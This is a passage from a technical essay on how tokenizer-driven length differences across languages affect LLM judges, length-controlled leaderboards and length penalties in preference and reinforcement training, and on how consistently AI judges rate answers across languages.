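If the language adds 100 tokens and the differences in content have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the length correction would hide half of δ, the judge's dislike of the language, and the analyst would conclude that the judge dislikes long answers. If the two answers are exact translations of each other and the language always adds the same number of tokens, v is zero and the correction hides the whole preference. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a regression with a term for language but none for length will attribute a real length bias to the language.

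Including both terms in the regression can separate the effects of language and length only if the data contain some long English answers and some short answers in the other language. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues raise this objection to AlpacaEval's length correction even for English. The correction relies on an assumption that statisticians call positivity, which here requires every model to have produced some answers that are short and some that are long relative to the baseline. AlpacaEval does not check this. After training, one of their models wrote answers that were 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7 points, which seemed too much given its results on a benchmark with known correct answers. They suspect that the correction failed but did not test this. They suggest prompting such models for shorter and longer answers to supply the missing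 lengths.

AlpacaEval fits the length coefficient separately for each model, which gives some protection against confusing language with length. If a model always answers in another language and the baseline is always in English, any preference the judge has for or against that language is the same in every pair, and the model term absorbs it. But the lack of overlap in length means the regression can't distinguish the length term from the model term. Suppose the baseline answers average 400 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the model's answers have the same content at p = 2. The length differences also average 400 with a standard deviation of 100, so the ratio inside the tanh is typically 4. One standard deviation either side of that, tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(5) is 0.9999, so the length term is nearly the same for every pair.

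In such a case, the outcome depends on a small penalty that Dubois and colleagues put on large values of φ, the length coefficient. The penalty makes the regression explain verdicts through the model term first, so most of any real length effect would stay in the "corrected" win rate. They added it because someone could exploit the lack of overlap to cheat. In their test, they cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without the penalty, the correction raised it to 25.9%, because the regression inferred that the model would nearly always win at equal length. With the penalty, the corrected rate was 12.2%.

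### The normalised difference

LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, also adjusts its rankings for length and formatting, under the name style control. The length term in its regression uses the difference between the two answers' lengths, A and B, divided by their sum:

(A − B) / (A + B).

When both answers are in the same language, p appears in every term and cancels:

(pA − pB) / (pA + pB) = (A − B) / (A + B).

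This holds for each pair separately, with no shared standard deviation, so a leaderboard can mix Hindi and English questions without giving more weight to length differences in either language. AlpacaEval's formula doesn't have this property.

For a pair that mixes languages, identical content gives

(pC − C) / (pC + C) = (p − 1) / (p + 1),

which is 1/3 when p = 2. That is the value for two English answers of which one is twice as long as the other. At Hindi's premium of 1.61 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the value is 0.23, and at Khmer's 3.24 it is 0.53. The effect on a ranking depends on the coefficient. Suppose that votes on English answers have produced a length coefficient of 0.6, and that people are evenly split between an English answer and its translation at p = 2. The regression expects the longer answer to gain 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 in log-odds from its length. Since it won only half the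 votes, the regression infers that its content is worse, and rates the model behind it as if it would win 45% of the time at equal length.

Such pairs should be rare on a leaderboard of this kind, because both models answer the same user and normally reply in that user's language. They would arise when one model replies in the wrong language, and would be much more common in a test that deliberately compares languages.

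### A price on every token

Training rules act on the model that writes the answers, so they can change what it learns to write. The simplest is a reward that subtracts a fixed amount λ for every token:

reward = quality − λpC.

If all training is in one language, a premium of p has the same effect as multiplying λ by p. A developer who carries over a setting that worked in English to a language with p = 2 unintentionally doubles the penalty for the same content. If training mixes languages, the same answer scores λ(p − 1)C lower in a language with premium p than in English.

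To see what such a rule encourages, suppose that quality is 0.2·ln(C), so each doubling of content adds the same amount, and that λ is 0.001. The best answer is the one where a little more content would add as much quality as it costs:

0.2 / C = 0.001p, so C = 200 / p.

The best answer has C = 200 in English and C = 100 in a language where p = 2. Both answers are 200 actual tokens long, but the second has half the content.

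The table gives the rewards for both amounts of content in both languages. The last column shows each reward minus the average of the two rewards in that language, a subtraction many current training methods use.

| Language | Content C | Actual tokens | Quality | Penalty | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 100 | 0.921 | 0.100 | 0.821 | −0.019 |
| English | 200 | 200 | 1.060 | 0.200 | 0.860 | +0.019 |
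| p = 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.921 | 0.200 | 0.721 | +0.031 |
| p = 2 | 200 | 400 | 1.060 | 0.400 | 0.660 | −0.031 |

The subtraction comes from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. A rule that took 0.14 off every answer in one language, regardless of length, would therefore have no effect on training, because it would lower the group's average by the same amount. In the table, the subtraction removes the gap between the best English reward, 0.860, and the best reward in the other language, 0.721. But the penalty also depends on how long each answer is relative to the others, and that part remains. Training therefore favours the longer answer in English and the shorter one in the other language.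 Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes how strongly training favours an answer but not which answer it favours.

How much content the model drops depends on the quality curve. Token counts come out equal across languages only when quality rises with the logarithm of C. If quality rises with the square root of C, the best amount of content falls with the square of p, so an answer at p = 2 has a quarter of the content and half the tokens of the English answer. If quality levels off, as with 1 − e^(−C/100), the best C is 230 in English and 161 at p = 2, where the answer takes 322 tokens. A question may also need a fixed amount of content, below which the answer is wrong. In that case, cutting a correct answer below that amount lowers its score in either language unless the penalty outweighs the value of being right.

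*Magistral* (2025) provides loose support for the logarithm. It describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, a model that writes out long working before it answers. The researchers shifted a trained model's weights by various amounts and measured each variant's average output length and reward. Between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward before any length penalty rose with the logarithm of length. But this compares variants of a model on mathematics and programming problems rather than short and long answers to the same question.

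The group average stops protecting against the fixed loss if a model can choose its language. When answers to one question come in both languages, the English version with C = 200 earns 0.860 and its translation earns 0.660, so training favours switching to English. *Magistral* describes a way to discourage language switching. The researchers translated 10% of the problems into six languages and gave an extra 0.1 when the problem, the working and the answer were all in the same language. Without such a rule, preliminary runs had often produced text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian, but the paper does not connect this with token counts.

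### Soft limits and hard cutoffs

Magistral's length rule does not put a price on every token. It has a maximum length, l_max, and a warning zone of width l_cache just below it. The penalty is

- 0 for answers up to l_max − l_cache tokens,
- 0.1 × (length − l_max + l_cache) / l_cache inside the warning zone,
- 0.1 for anything longer.

A response gets 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 for a correct answer. The researchers first allowed responses of up to 16,000 tokens without a penalty, then raised the limit to 24,000 and later 32,000 during training.

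In a language with premium p, the penalty-free zone holds only 1/p as much content as in English. Serval measured a premium of 1.40 for Chinese news with Mistral's Tekken tokenizer, so 16,000 tokens of Chinese hold about as much content as 11,400 tokens of English. For mathematical working, the English equivalent is probably higher than 11,400, because formulas and code take about the same number of tokens in any language. Inside the warning zone, each unit of content adds p times as much penalty as in English. A response that stays below that zone in both languages is not penalized in either, so the premium matters only for the longest responses, whereas a penalty on every token affects answers of any length.

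The cutoff beyond the soft limit can reduce the reward far more than the soft limit does. Suppose the warning zone is 4,000 tokens wide and the maximum is 20,000. Reasoning that takes 12,000 tokens in English gets no penalty. At p = 1.4, the same reasoning takes 16,800 tokens and loses 0.02. At p = 1.8, it would take 21,600, and the system would stop the model before it reached its answer. *Magistral* gives a reward of zero to a response without the required format, so the model would also lose the 0.9 for correctness. Within a group, this again favours shorter reasoning, and if every response hits the cutoff, the model learns nothing from that group.

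Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9 percentage points lower on translated competition problems than on the English originals. The model it started from had a similar gap, so the results don't suggest that the length rule caused Magistral Medium's lower scores.

Some evaluations also use hard cutoffs. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) adds a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, and an answer that exceeds it automatically loses. The limit for each instruction is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit in almost half of cases.

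Because this rule counts words, p is a ratio of word counts, and languages with long words benefit. A limit of 12 words would accept OpenAI's Russian greeting, which has 10, and reject the English one, which has 17. Developers could avoid most of this advantage by rebuilding the benchmark in each language with the same method for setting limits, because the limits would then come from the three models' answers in that language. The advantage would remain if they translated the instructions but kept the English limits.

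Measures of efficiency for reasoning models raise the same issue in a milder form. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening such models' working, names accuracy and the number of tokens as the two main measures. One combined score it describes is the square of accuracy divided by average length, A²/T. Within a single language and tokenizer, p divides every model's score equally, so the ranking doesn't change. Across languages, a model with 60% accuracy in English would need 85% accuracy in a language where p = 2 to get the same score for working with the same content. Comparing models with different tokenizers causes a similar distortion even in English.

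### Sums and averages in preference training

Length also affects training through how a method combines token probabilities. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The negative of this sum is the answer's summed surprise, and dividing that by the number of tokens gives the per-token surprise.

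Splitting a text into more tokens doesn't in itself change its summed surprise. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/8. If the tokenizer splits the word in two, the model might give the first piece 1/4 and the second 1/2, for the same product of 1/8. The summed surprise is ln 8, or 2.08, either way, but the average per token falls from 2.08 to 1.04. Averaging therefore makes finely split text look more predictable. Real models don't follow this arithmetic exactly, and they may also predict a language less well for reasons unrelated to splitting.

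Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses sums. It trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, by treating the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its reward. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write this reward as

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy from before training, and β sets the scale. The loss is the one used for ordinary reward models, with this r as the score. At the start the two models are identical, so every reward is zero and no language has an advantage.

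Differences between languages can build up as training proceeds. If training shifts the log-probability of each token by the same amount in two languages, rewards grow p times as fast in the language with p times as many tokens. The loss gives less weight to pairs whose rewards are already far apart (0.27 for a difference of 1, 0.12 for a difference of 2), so pairs in that language would lose influence on training sooner. If training shifts each word by the same amount regardless of its token count, rewards grow at the same rate in both languages. The formula doesn't determine which assumption is closer to the truth.

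SimPO, a later method, drops the reference copy and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward, which keeps long answers within a language from gaining or losing through length alone. It also requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. For example, two English answers of 100 tokens each might have summed surprises of 120 and 150. Their averages are 1.2 and 1.5, a difference of 0.3. If their translations have the same summed surprises but take 200 tokens each, the difference is 0.15. Averaging therefore introduces a factor of 1/p between languages. Because the margin is fixed, the model has to separate the translated pair further in total probability to meet it.

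Suppose an English answer has 100 tokens, its translation has 200, and both have a summed surprise of 120. The two answers are equal by the sum, but the average is 1.2 per token for the English answer and 0.6 for the translation. The translation therefore starts with a lead that comes only from the token count. If the English answer is the preferred one, training has to overcome that lead first.

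Some methods use length alone to decide which response is preferred. Zhu and Li describe a version of SimPO that always treats the shorter of two sampled responses as better, regardless of whether it is correct. When both responses are in the same language, p cannot change which one is shorter. If a model answered once in English and once in a language that uses more tokens, the rule would pick the English response whenever the two had the same content.

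### Measuring against a reference in the same language

A rule can avoid much of this by comparing each answer with a text in its own language. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, did so when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model to simplify sentences, in separate runs on English, Catalan and Spanish data. Before training, the model often failed to stop and went on writing until it reached the maximum length. The standard measure of simplification rewarded this, because extra text has more chances to match words in the human-written reference. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by a length factor. With ΔL for the number of words by which an output exceeds the reference and L_ref for the length of the reference, the factor is

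- 1 if ΔL is at most 5 words,
- exp(−4 · ΔL / L_ref) if ΔL is more than 5 words.

Over the English run, the share of outputs that triggered the penalty fell from almost 50% to between 0 and 5%, and all three trained models stopped over-generating.

In the exponential, p cancels because the excess and the reference length grow in proportion, but the five-word allowance is fixed. A 24-word output with a 20-word reference is 4 words over, which is within the allowance, so it keeps its full reward. In a language that needs 1.5 times as many words, the same texts have 36 and 30 words. The excess is then 6 words, which is above the allowance, and the factor falls to exp(−0.8), or 0.45. An allowance of 25% of the reference length would treat the two cases alike.

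This kind of rule needs a reference of suitable length for every training example, which is easy to get for simplification but hard for open-ended questions. Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues machine-translated their references into Catalan and Spanish, so the wordier a translation was, the looser the limit would have been.

Where there is no reference, a developer could divide each token count by the language's average premium before applying the penalty. In the worked example, this would restore the best answer to C = 200 in both languages, but the answer at p = 2 would then run to 400 tokens and take more time and computation. Whether the adjustment is right therefore depends on the purpose of the penalty. A developer who wants to discourage padding has no reason to allow less content in Hindi than in English. If the aim is to limit the cost of running the model, correcting for language means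 accepting the expense of the extra tokens. An average premium would also overcorrect for answers that are mostly code or formulas.

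## How far a judge agrees with itself from one language to another

Researchers can work out how a length rule affects a language from its formula, but they have to test a judge to learn how it treats different languages. The simplest test is to give the judge the same content in several languages and count how often its verdict stays the same. Several judges did badly on such a test in 2025, while the best judge in a different test in 2026 did very well. Neither result directly shows whether a judge is unfair to a language.

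### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two raters who each call nine answers in ten correct will often agree even if neither has read the answers. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters and corrects for agreement by chance. In multilingual tests, each language version counts as a separate rater, although the same model gives all the verdicts.

Suppose a judge marks four answers, each in three languages:

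| Answer | English | Hindi | Swahili | Language pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | correct | correct | incorrect | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | incorrect | incorrect | correct | 1 of 3 |

The observed agreement is the average of the last column, 0.667. Half of the 12 verdicts are "correct", so two verdicts drawn at random would match with a probability of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is the agreement above chance, divided by the most there could be:

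κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

If the judge had given the opposite verdict on answers 3 and 4 in every language, the same language pairs would agree, so the observed agreement would still be 0.667. But ten of the 12 verdicts would be "correct", which would raise the chance agreement to 0.722 and lower kappa to −0.20. When nearly all verdicts are the same, a few changes are enough to bring kappa close to zero.

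Raw agreement has the opposite weakness. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges that gave nearly everything the same label, such as "safe", had high raw agreement, but this was weak evidence that they were reliable. The paper recommends reporting both figures.

### Judging correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as pointwise judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which was trained specifically for multilingual use. The five tasks were mathematics, translation, summaries, dialogue and questions about a passage. Together they covered 25 languages, though the dialogue task had only four. The instructions were in English and named the language of the answer. Each judge gave a yes-or-no verdict in one test and a grade from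 1 to 5 in another.

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. The values in their results table average less than that, 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. These figures look alarming, but the judges saw only the datasets' own reference answers, which are all supposed to be correct. A good judge should therefore say "correct" nearly every time, and that is the situation in which kappa is hardest to interpret. The share of "correct" verdicts gives the chance agreement, so it's possible to work back from kappa to the raw agreement:

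| Judge and task | Verdicts of "correct" | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, questions about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, questions about a passage | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3, questions about a passage | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries is the highest in the study, but GPT-3.5 has higher raw agreement and far fewer wrong verdicts on the passage questions. Llama's 69% is a problem by either measure.

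Fu and Liu then looked for causes and found that agreement with the English verdicts was higher for European languages. On the passage questions, Cohen's kappa, a version of the statistic for two raters, was between 0.30 and 0.61 for Spanish and German. For one judge marking mathematics in Telugu, it was 0.002. Agreement was also mostly higher for yes-or-no verdicts than for grades.

Prompt wording had a modest effect. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grade raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the passage questions and from 0.11 to 0.13 on translation. Adding detailed rules for each grade then lowered kappa on the passage questions from 0.32 to 0.22.

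Larger models were not reliably more consistent across languages, and the Qwen2.5 family showed no steady trend from 7 to 72 billion parameters. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested judges that read images as well as text, likewise found model size a poor predictor of how well a judge handles different languages. Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly improve consistency, but they base this on one model, Aya Expanse. Its average kappa for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.27, the same as Qwen2.5's and below GPT-4o's 0.34, and these models differ in much more than their training languages.

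They propose a majority vote of the three open models as a remedy. They compare it with the worst of the three because a user may not know which one that is. The vote had a higher kappa than the worst judge in eight of ten comparisons but beat the best judge in only two, so a user who can test the judges first will usually do better by using the best one.

### Higher agreement in 2026

A more recent test avoids the problem of one-sided verdicts. Liu, Fan and Fu (2026), in *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?*, paired each of 311 multiple-choice exam questions in 23 languages once with its correct answer and once with a wrong answer. Jev, a typed decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, had to judge whether the given answer was right, so half the verdicts should be "yes".

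| Judge | Kappa over 23 languages | Same verdict as in English | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 93.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 68.8% |

The jump from 0.3 to 0.95 overstates the progress, because the 2025 test used only correct answers and different tasks. But 97.8% agreement with English is high, and GPT-6.1 loses only about four points of accuracy in Yoruba, its weakest language. The cheaper judges still get much worse in Yoruba. Having little training text doesn't always lead to disagreement. Jev gave the same verdict as in English for 77.5% of answers in Yoruba, but for 96.8% in Albanian, which also counts as lower-resource in this dataset.

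### Choosing between translated answers

In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) built a test of preferences in 23 languages besides English. They started from RewardBench, an English collection of 2,985 chat, safety and reasoning prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer that people had checked. They removed some coding tasks that are hard to translate and items that make sense only in English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". That left 2,869 pairs per language. They also added a small set of preferences between translations.

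The researchers translated the RewardBench pairs with Google Translate, reviewed the output by hand, and removed items with several errors. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same translations to professional human translators, but the original paper contradicts this and lists the lack of human-written translations among its limitations.

Native speakers checked a sample in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Their choices matched the labeled preference in 80% to 87% of cases before the researchers refined the data and in 94% to 98% afterwards. These gains don't reflect translation quality alone, because most of the disagreements arose when annotators chose a helpful but harmful answer over a refusal. The researchers settled these cases by discussing them with the annotators and updating labels.

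A judge that changes its verdict between languages may be right to do so if a clumsy translation spoiled the better answer. Gureja and colleagues found that judges were 1 to 3 points more accurate on Google's translations than on those of a weaker open model, so part of any gap between languages may come from the translation.

The table gives accuracy for three judges and the average over all 23 models in the paper's full results. Guessing would score 50%.

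| Language | GPT-4 Turbo | URM-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | Tülu 2.5 13B (reward model) | Average of 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 83.9 | 79.4 | 75.2 | 70.5 |
| French | 85.2 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 70.3 |
| Chinese | 83.1 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 68.1 |
| Arabic | 83.7 | 76.7 | 61.9 | 66.1 |
| Hindi | 83.2 | 72.9 | 56.3 | 64.7 |
| Hebrew | 82.4 | 64.0 | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| Persian | 81.9 | 74.2 | 57.7 | 64.1 |

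Language barely matters for GPT-4 Turbo, while Tülu 2.5 performs close to chance in Hindi. On average, prompted language models scored about 3 points lower in other languages than in English, and trained reward models scored more than 8 points lower. Arabic has the lowest accuracy according to the paper's text, at 62.8%, but Persian is lowest in the full results. None of the languages is lower-resource, since the classification the paper uses puts them all in the middle or high group.

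A more accurate judge can be less consistent across languages. Gemma 2 9B averaged 76.6% accuracy and Llama 3 70B averaged 71.8%, but Llama's choices in other languages matched its own English choices more often.

Consistency on such pairs also does not show whether a judge has a length bias. Translation usually changes the length of both answers by a similar factor, so the longer one stays longer. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have a kappa close to 1.

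### Judges that change places

Different judges can also respond differently to the same change of language. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models score the code that AI agents had written for 55 software tasks. They used eight languages and three judging set-ups, for a total of 7,920 runs. Only the language of the judge's prompt varied, and the code stayed the same.

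The judges were ranked by the average score each one gave, so the top judge is the most generous, not necessarily the best. The order changed with the language in 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, and the changes remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored the work 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 did when the prompt was in English, but 11.3 points lower when it was in Spanish. GPT-4o was the most generous judge in English, Chinese and Turkish, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most generous in the other five languages. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarises an earlier five-language study with a similar result, in which the judges also agreed little with one another within each language.

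The language of the instructions doesn't always matter this much. When Liu and colleagues translated Jev's instructions but not the exam questions, its accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 89.2%, although the input became 13.5% longer. But they tested a single judge and measured its accuracy, not its generosity.

Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels. It uses double centering, a standard operation in the analysis of variance. For each combination of judge and language, it computes

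correction = average score − judge's average − language's average + overall average,

and subtracts the result from every score in that combination. Take two invented judges:

| | English | Spanish | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 82 | 54 | 68 |
| Judge B | 58 | 62 | 60 |
| Language's average | 70 | 58 | 64 |

Judge A leads by 24 points in English and trails by 8 in Spanish. For judge A in English, the correction is 82 − 68 − 70 + 64 = 8. It is −8 for judge A in Spanish, −8 for judge B in English and +8 for judge B in Spanish. Subtracting these gives:

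| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 74 | 62 |
| Judge B | 66 | 54 |

Judge A now leads by 8 points in both languages. The method guarantees this agreement on the data used to compute the corrections, so it has to be tested on other tasks, where the corrections largely work too. Mahmood and colleagues measured how similar the judges' order was from language to language with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On tasks not used to compute the corrections, it rose from 0.650 to 0.902.

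The correction can also remove real differences between judges. If judge B scores higher in Spanish because it understands Spanish instructions better than judge A does, the method treats that skill as an error. Mahmood and colleagues accept this and recommend the method only for users who want one ranking of judges for all languages.

The correction also can't detect a shift that all judges share. Suppose both judges had scored the Spanish work 5 points lower, at 49 and 57. The Spanish average would also fall by 5, cancelling the change in each Spanish score. The two judges' averages and the overall average would each fall by 2.5, and those changes would cancel each other. All four corrections would stay at plus or minus 8, so the corrected Spanish scores would be 5 points lower. For the same reason, the correction leaves the 12-point gap between English and Spanish in the corrected table.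 Comparing judges with one another can't show whether such a gap is an error, so checking it requires an outside standard, such as scores from people.

Mahmood and colleagues compared their method with human preferences. Five judges scored the preferred and rejected answers from M-RewardBench separately, in seven languages. For 100 items per language, the researchers averaged the five judges' score differences and checked whether the average favored the preferred answer, counting a tie as a failure. Agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after the correction. They call this increase their strongest external evidence that the method is useful.

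That rise is hard to explain. Within each language, the corrections add up to zero across the judges, so they can't change the judges' average. In the example, the English average is 70 both before and after. If the researchers weighted all five judges equally, as they describe, each item's average should have stayed the same, and so should the 68.7%. Rounding errors may have turned some exact ties into tiny leads, about half of which would then count as successes. Even a real gain would not show better agreement with native speakers of the other languages, because the labels are people's preferences about the English originals.

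### What low agreement means for fairness

A judge that is consistent and accurate on exam questions can still disagree with people about which of two answers is better. Liu and colleagues also tested their judges on MENLO, a set of human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties. GPT-6.1 matched the human preference in 72.0% of pairs and Qwen3.8 in 74.7%, although Qwen3.8 had been much less consistent across languages.

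Researchers often don't compare AI judges with people in the languages where the comparison would be most informative. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with people or with reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. For example, one team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers had no such check, and three of those used AI judges on text in lower-resource languages.

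Low agreement doesn't by itself mean that a judge favours or penalizes a language. Suppose a judge accepts 50 of 100 answers in English. In Hindi, it rejects ten of those and accepts ten others. Raw agreement is 80% and kappa is 0.60, but the judge accepts 50 answers in each language. Now suppose it accepts the same 50 in Hindi and 20 more. Raw agreement is again 80% and kappa is 0.58, but Hindi answers now pass 70% of the time. Kappa is almost the same in both cases, although the pass rate changes only in the second. The first case can still be bad for Hindi speakers if the changed verdicts are new mistakes. Some changes may also be unrelated to language, because a model can give different verdicts when asked the same thing twice.

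A judge can agree with itself closely across languages and still be unfair, because raising every score in one language by the same amount doesn't change which answer wins each pair. Zhou and colleagues found such shifts between languages on M-RewardBench, in judges with high pairwise accuracy.

Researchers can tell whether disagreement favours a language only by looking at the direction of the changes, as Liu and colleagues did with the exam questions. In seven lower-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts were wrong where its English verdict had been right, and the reverse was true of only 1.4%. Most of Jev's new mistakes were wrong answers that it accepted. Qwen3.8 was also less reliable in these languages than in English, but its new mistakes were mainly right answers that it rejected.

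## Whether judges favour longer answers equally in every language

A judge can give consistent verdicts across languages and still favour longer answers. Measuring this bias in a given language requires either human verdicts on the same answers or pairs of answers that differ only in length, and few researchers have collected either outside English. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that letting small Qwen3 models reason before judging made their verdicts more accurate across languages and steadier when a wrong answer was made wordier. But they ran the wordiness test only on English pairs.

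The estimates that do exist differ between languages. Small samples and differences between the human annotators could account for much of the variation.

### Judges and people on the same answers

*PRIMEAPE* compares 12 prompted language models with people in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. The researchers collected 125 English instructions and translated 20 of them by hand into each of the other languages. Five models answered every instruction, giving ten pairs of answers per instruction. After annotators rejected some pairs, 1,242 remained in English and 86 to 200 in each of the other languages.

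The 15 annotators were native or near-native speakers. For each pair of answers, one annotator chose answer A, answer B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and a reviewer checked the work. The AI judges made the same five choices twice, once with the answers in each order, following instructions in the language of the answers.

Length bias here is the share of comparisons in which judges favour the longer answer, minus the same share for people, with a tie counting as half. On average, judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. The fourth column below leaves out three small models that often gave no readable verdict. The last column covers only comparisons where the annotator chose a tie and the judge did not.

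| Language | People favour longer | Judges minus people, 12 judges | Judges minus people, 9 judges | Judges favour longer when people tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9% | +7.5 | +8.2 | 66.7% |
| French | 60.5% | +3.1 | +5.2 | 66.8% |
| Spanish | 53.6% | +8.9 | +10.8 | 79.4% |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | +8.9 | +9.7 | 69.8% |
| Urdu | 63.9% | +8.1 | +10.7 | 74.9% |
| Hindi | 77.0% | −2.8 | +0.4 | 65.3% |
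| Yoruba | 59.5% | −0.7 | +0.5 | 53.6% |

The judges favoured the longer answer in 74.2% of Hindi comparisons, more than in any other language. They appear to have no length bias in Hindi when compared with the annotators, because the Hindi annotators favoured longer answers even more often. When those annotators rated a pair as a tie, the judges favoured the longer answer about as much as in English. The apparent lack of bias in Hindi therefore probably reflects the annotators more than the judges. Each pair had only one annotator, so we can't tell whether other Hindi speakers would have chosen the same answers.

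The last column avoids that problem but can be based on very few pairs. Spanish annotators judged only five of 86 pairs tied on overall quality, and 11 on naturalness. If each criterion counts equally, as elsewhere in these results, a few pairs strongly affect the Spanish figure of 79.4%. The average over all languages is 68.7%.

Individual judges differ about as much as languages do:

| Judge | English | Spanish | Urdu | Hindi | Yoruba | Average of seven languages |
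|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +14.5 | +16.7 | +13.1 | +7.0 | +3.4 | +11.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +10.8 | +13.2 | +14.2 | +3.5 | +7.6 | +9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +9.4 | +11.0 | +12.7 | +2.4 | −2.7 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5 | −4.4 | +12.4 | +9.3 | +0.1 | −2.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4.8 | +8.3 | +7.8 | −2.4 | −5.3 | +2.8 |

All five judges have lower figures in Hindi and Yoruba than in Spanish and Urdu. Every judge's figures depend on the same human verdicts, so an unusual set of annotators would shift all five together, and the shared pattern doesn't amount to five independent confirmations. Unlike the other judges, GPT-5 favours longer answers less than people do in English and much more than people do in Spanish.

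The English figures are also hard to compare with the others because older models wrote most of the English answers, and the English set has 105 extra instructions, including some to summarise news articles. The researchers warn against attributing differences between the seven sets to language alone.

Answer length also depends on which model wrote the answer. In all six languages other than English, GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average (395 words in Norwegian, against 137 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so a judge that prefers its style will seem to prefer longer answers. GPT-4o-mini favours its own answers by 10 points more than people and unrelated judges do, so some of its apparent length bias may be a preference for its own writing. That preference can't explain all of it, because its length bias is also large in English, where it wrote none of the answers.

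The bias depends on how much the answers differ in length. When the lengths differed by less than 25%, the rates at which judges and people favoured the longer answer on overall quality were within 0.2 points of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than people did. Judges seem to be responding to length itself, but very long answers also tend to differ in content, and judges may value extra content more than people do.

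*PRIMEAPE* measures length by counting strings between spaces. This is usually enough because both answers in a pair are in the same language, and the count only has to identify the longer one. Counting characters or tokens would nearly always identify the same answer, unless the two are close in length. The method would be a poor way to compare a Norwegian answer with an English one, because Norwegian joins words into compounds. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives the example of *informasjonstetthet*, or "information density". The method would fail for languages written without spaces, such as Chinese or Thai.

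### Little length bias in Yoruba, or guessing?

When annotators rated two Yoruba answers as tied, judges that chose a winner picked the longer answer 53.6% of the time. A judge that ignores length would pick it about 50% of the time, as would a judge that can't read Yoruba and picks at random.

Phi-4-mini gave a readable verdict in only 1.9% of cases and Llama 3.1-8B in 12.9%. Qwen2.5-7B did so in 55.8%, but only about 35% of its readable verdicts matched the annotators', roughly the rate expected from guessing among three options.

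The best judges did much better. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators in 73.2% of Yoruba verdicts and GPT-5 in 71.7%, both above their own averages over the seven languages. These figures somewhat overstate the judges' skill, because always giving the most common label for each criterion would score 69.4%. But on a measure that gives A, B and tie equal weight, Gemini scored 49.7, while always giving the most common label scored 27.1. Both judges also favoured longer answers slightly less often than people did, so the weak response to length in Yoruba seems real, at least for these two judges.

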